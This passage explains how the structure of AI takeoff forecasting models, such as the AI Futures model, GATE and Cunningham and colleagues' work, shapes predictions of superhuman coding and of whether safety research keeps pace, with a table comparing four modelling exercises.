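Changing a model's equations can affect its forecast more than new data does. The earlier version of the AI Futures forecast predicted a superhuman coder in 2027 or 2028 with median parameters, and the December 2025 version predicted one in 2032. Most of the difference came from a new way of modelling how AI speeds up research. By contrast, the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that new data alone moved the Full Takeoff Model's forecast for artificial general intelligence from 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

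Forecasters sometimes use their judgement to adjust a model's results for what its equations leave out. One AI Futures forecaster's runs gave a 43 percent chance of superintelligence within three years of automated coding. The forecaster raised that chance to 60 percent. An important reason was that the model leaves out the automation of hardware research, chip production and the wider economy.

Cunningham and colleagues show how a small change in a model's structure can stop an explosion. Suppose training an AI system involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 1,000 times as efficient slightly less than doubles overall efficiency, because the other still uses as much computing power as before. Progress speeds up for a while and then stalls. A model with one overall measure of efficiency and a constant r would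 not show this pattern, whatever the value of r.

Whether a model can show the effect of a slower safety sector also depends on its equations. The table compares how four of the published exercises treat research productivity.

| Exercise | Method | Research covered | Separate research productivity by sector? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden | Random draws | Software | No |
| GATE | Values set by users, ready-made bundles | Hardware and software | Yes, λ and β for each |
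| AI Futures Model | Random draws | Software, divided into coding and research taste | No |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Break-even value | AI algorithms | No |

Gan's worst-case regret comparison of 13 versions of safety research comes closer because it varies both the productivity of that research and some of its equations. But it covers only one laboratory's takeoff period.

A random-draw study with a separate safety sector would also need an assumption about whether the two sectors' productivities tend to be high or low together. They might, if AI turns out to be good at research in general. In the example with four cases, risk rises a quarter of the time if r_a and r_b are independent, never if they are always equal, and half the time if one is always high when the other is low.
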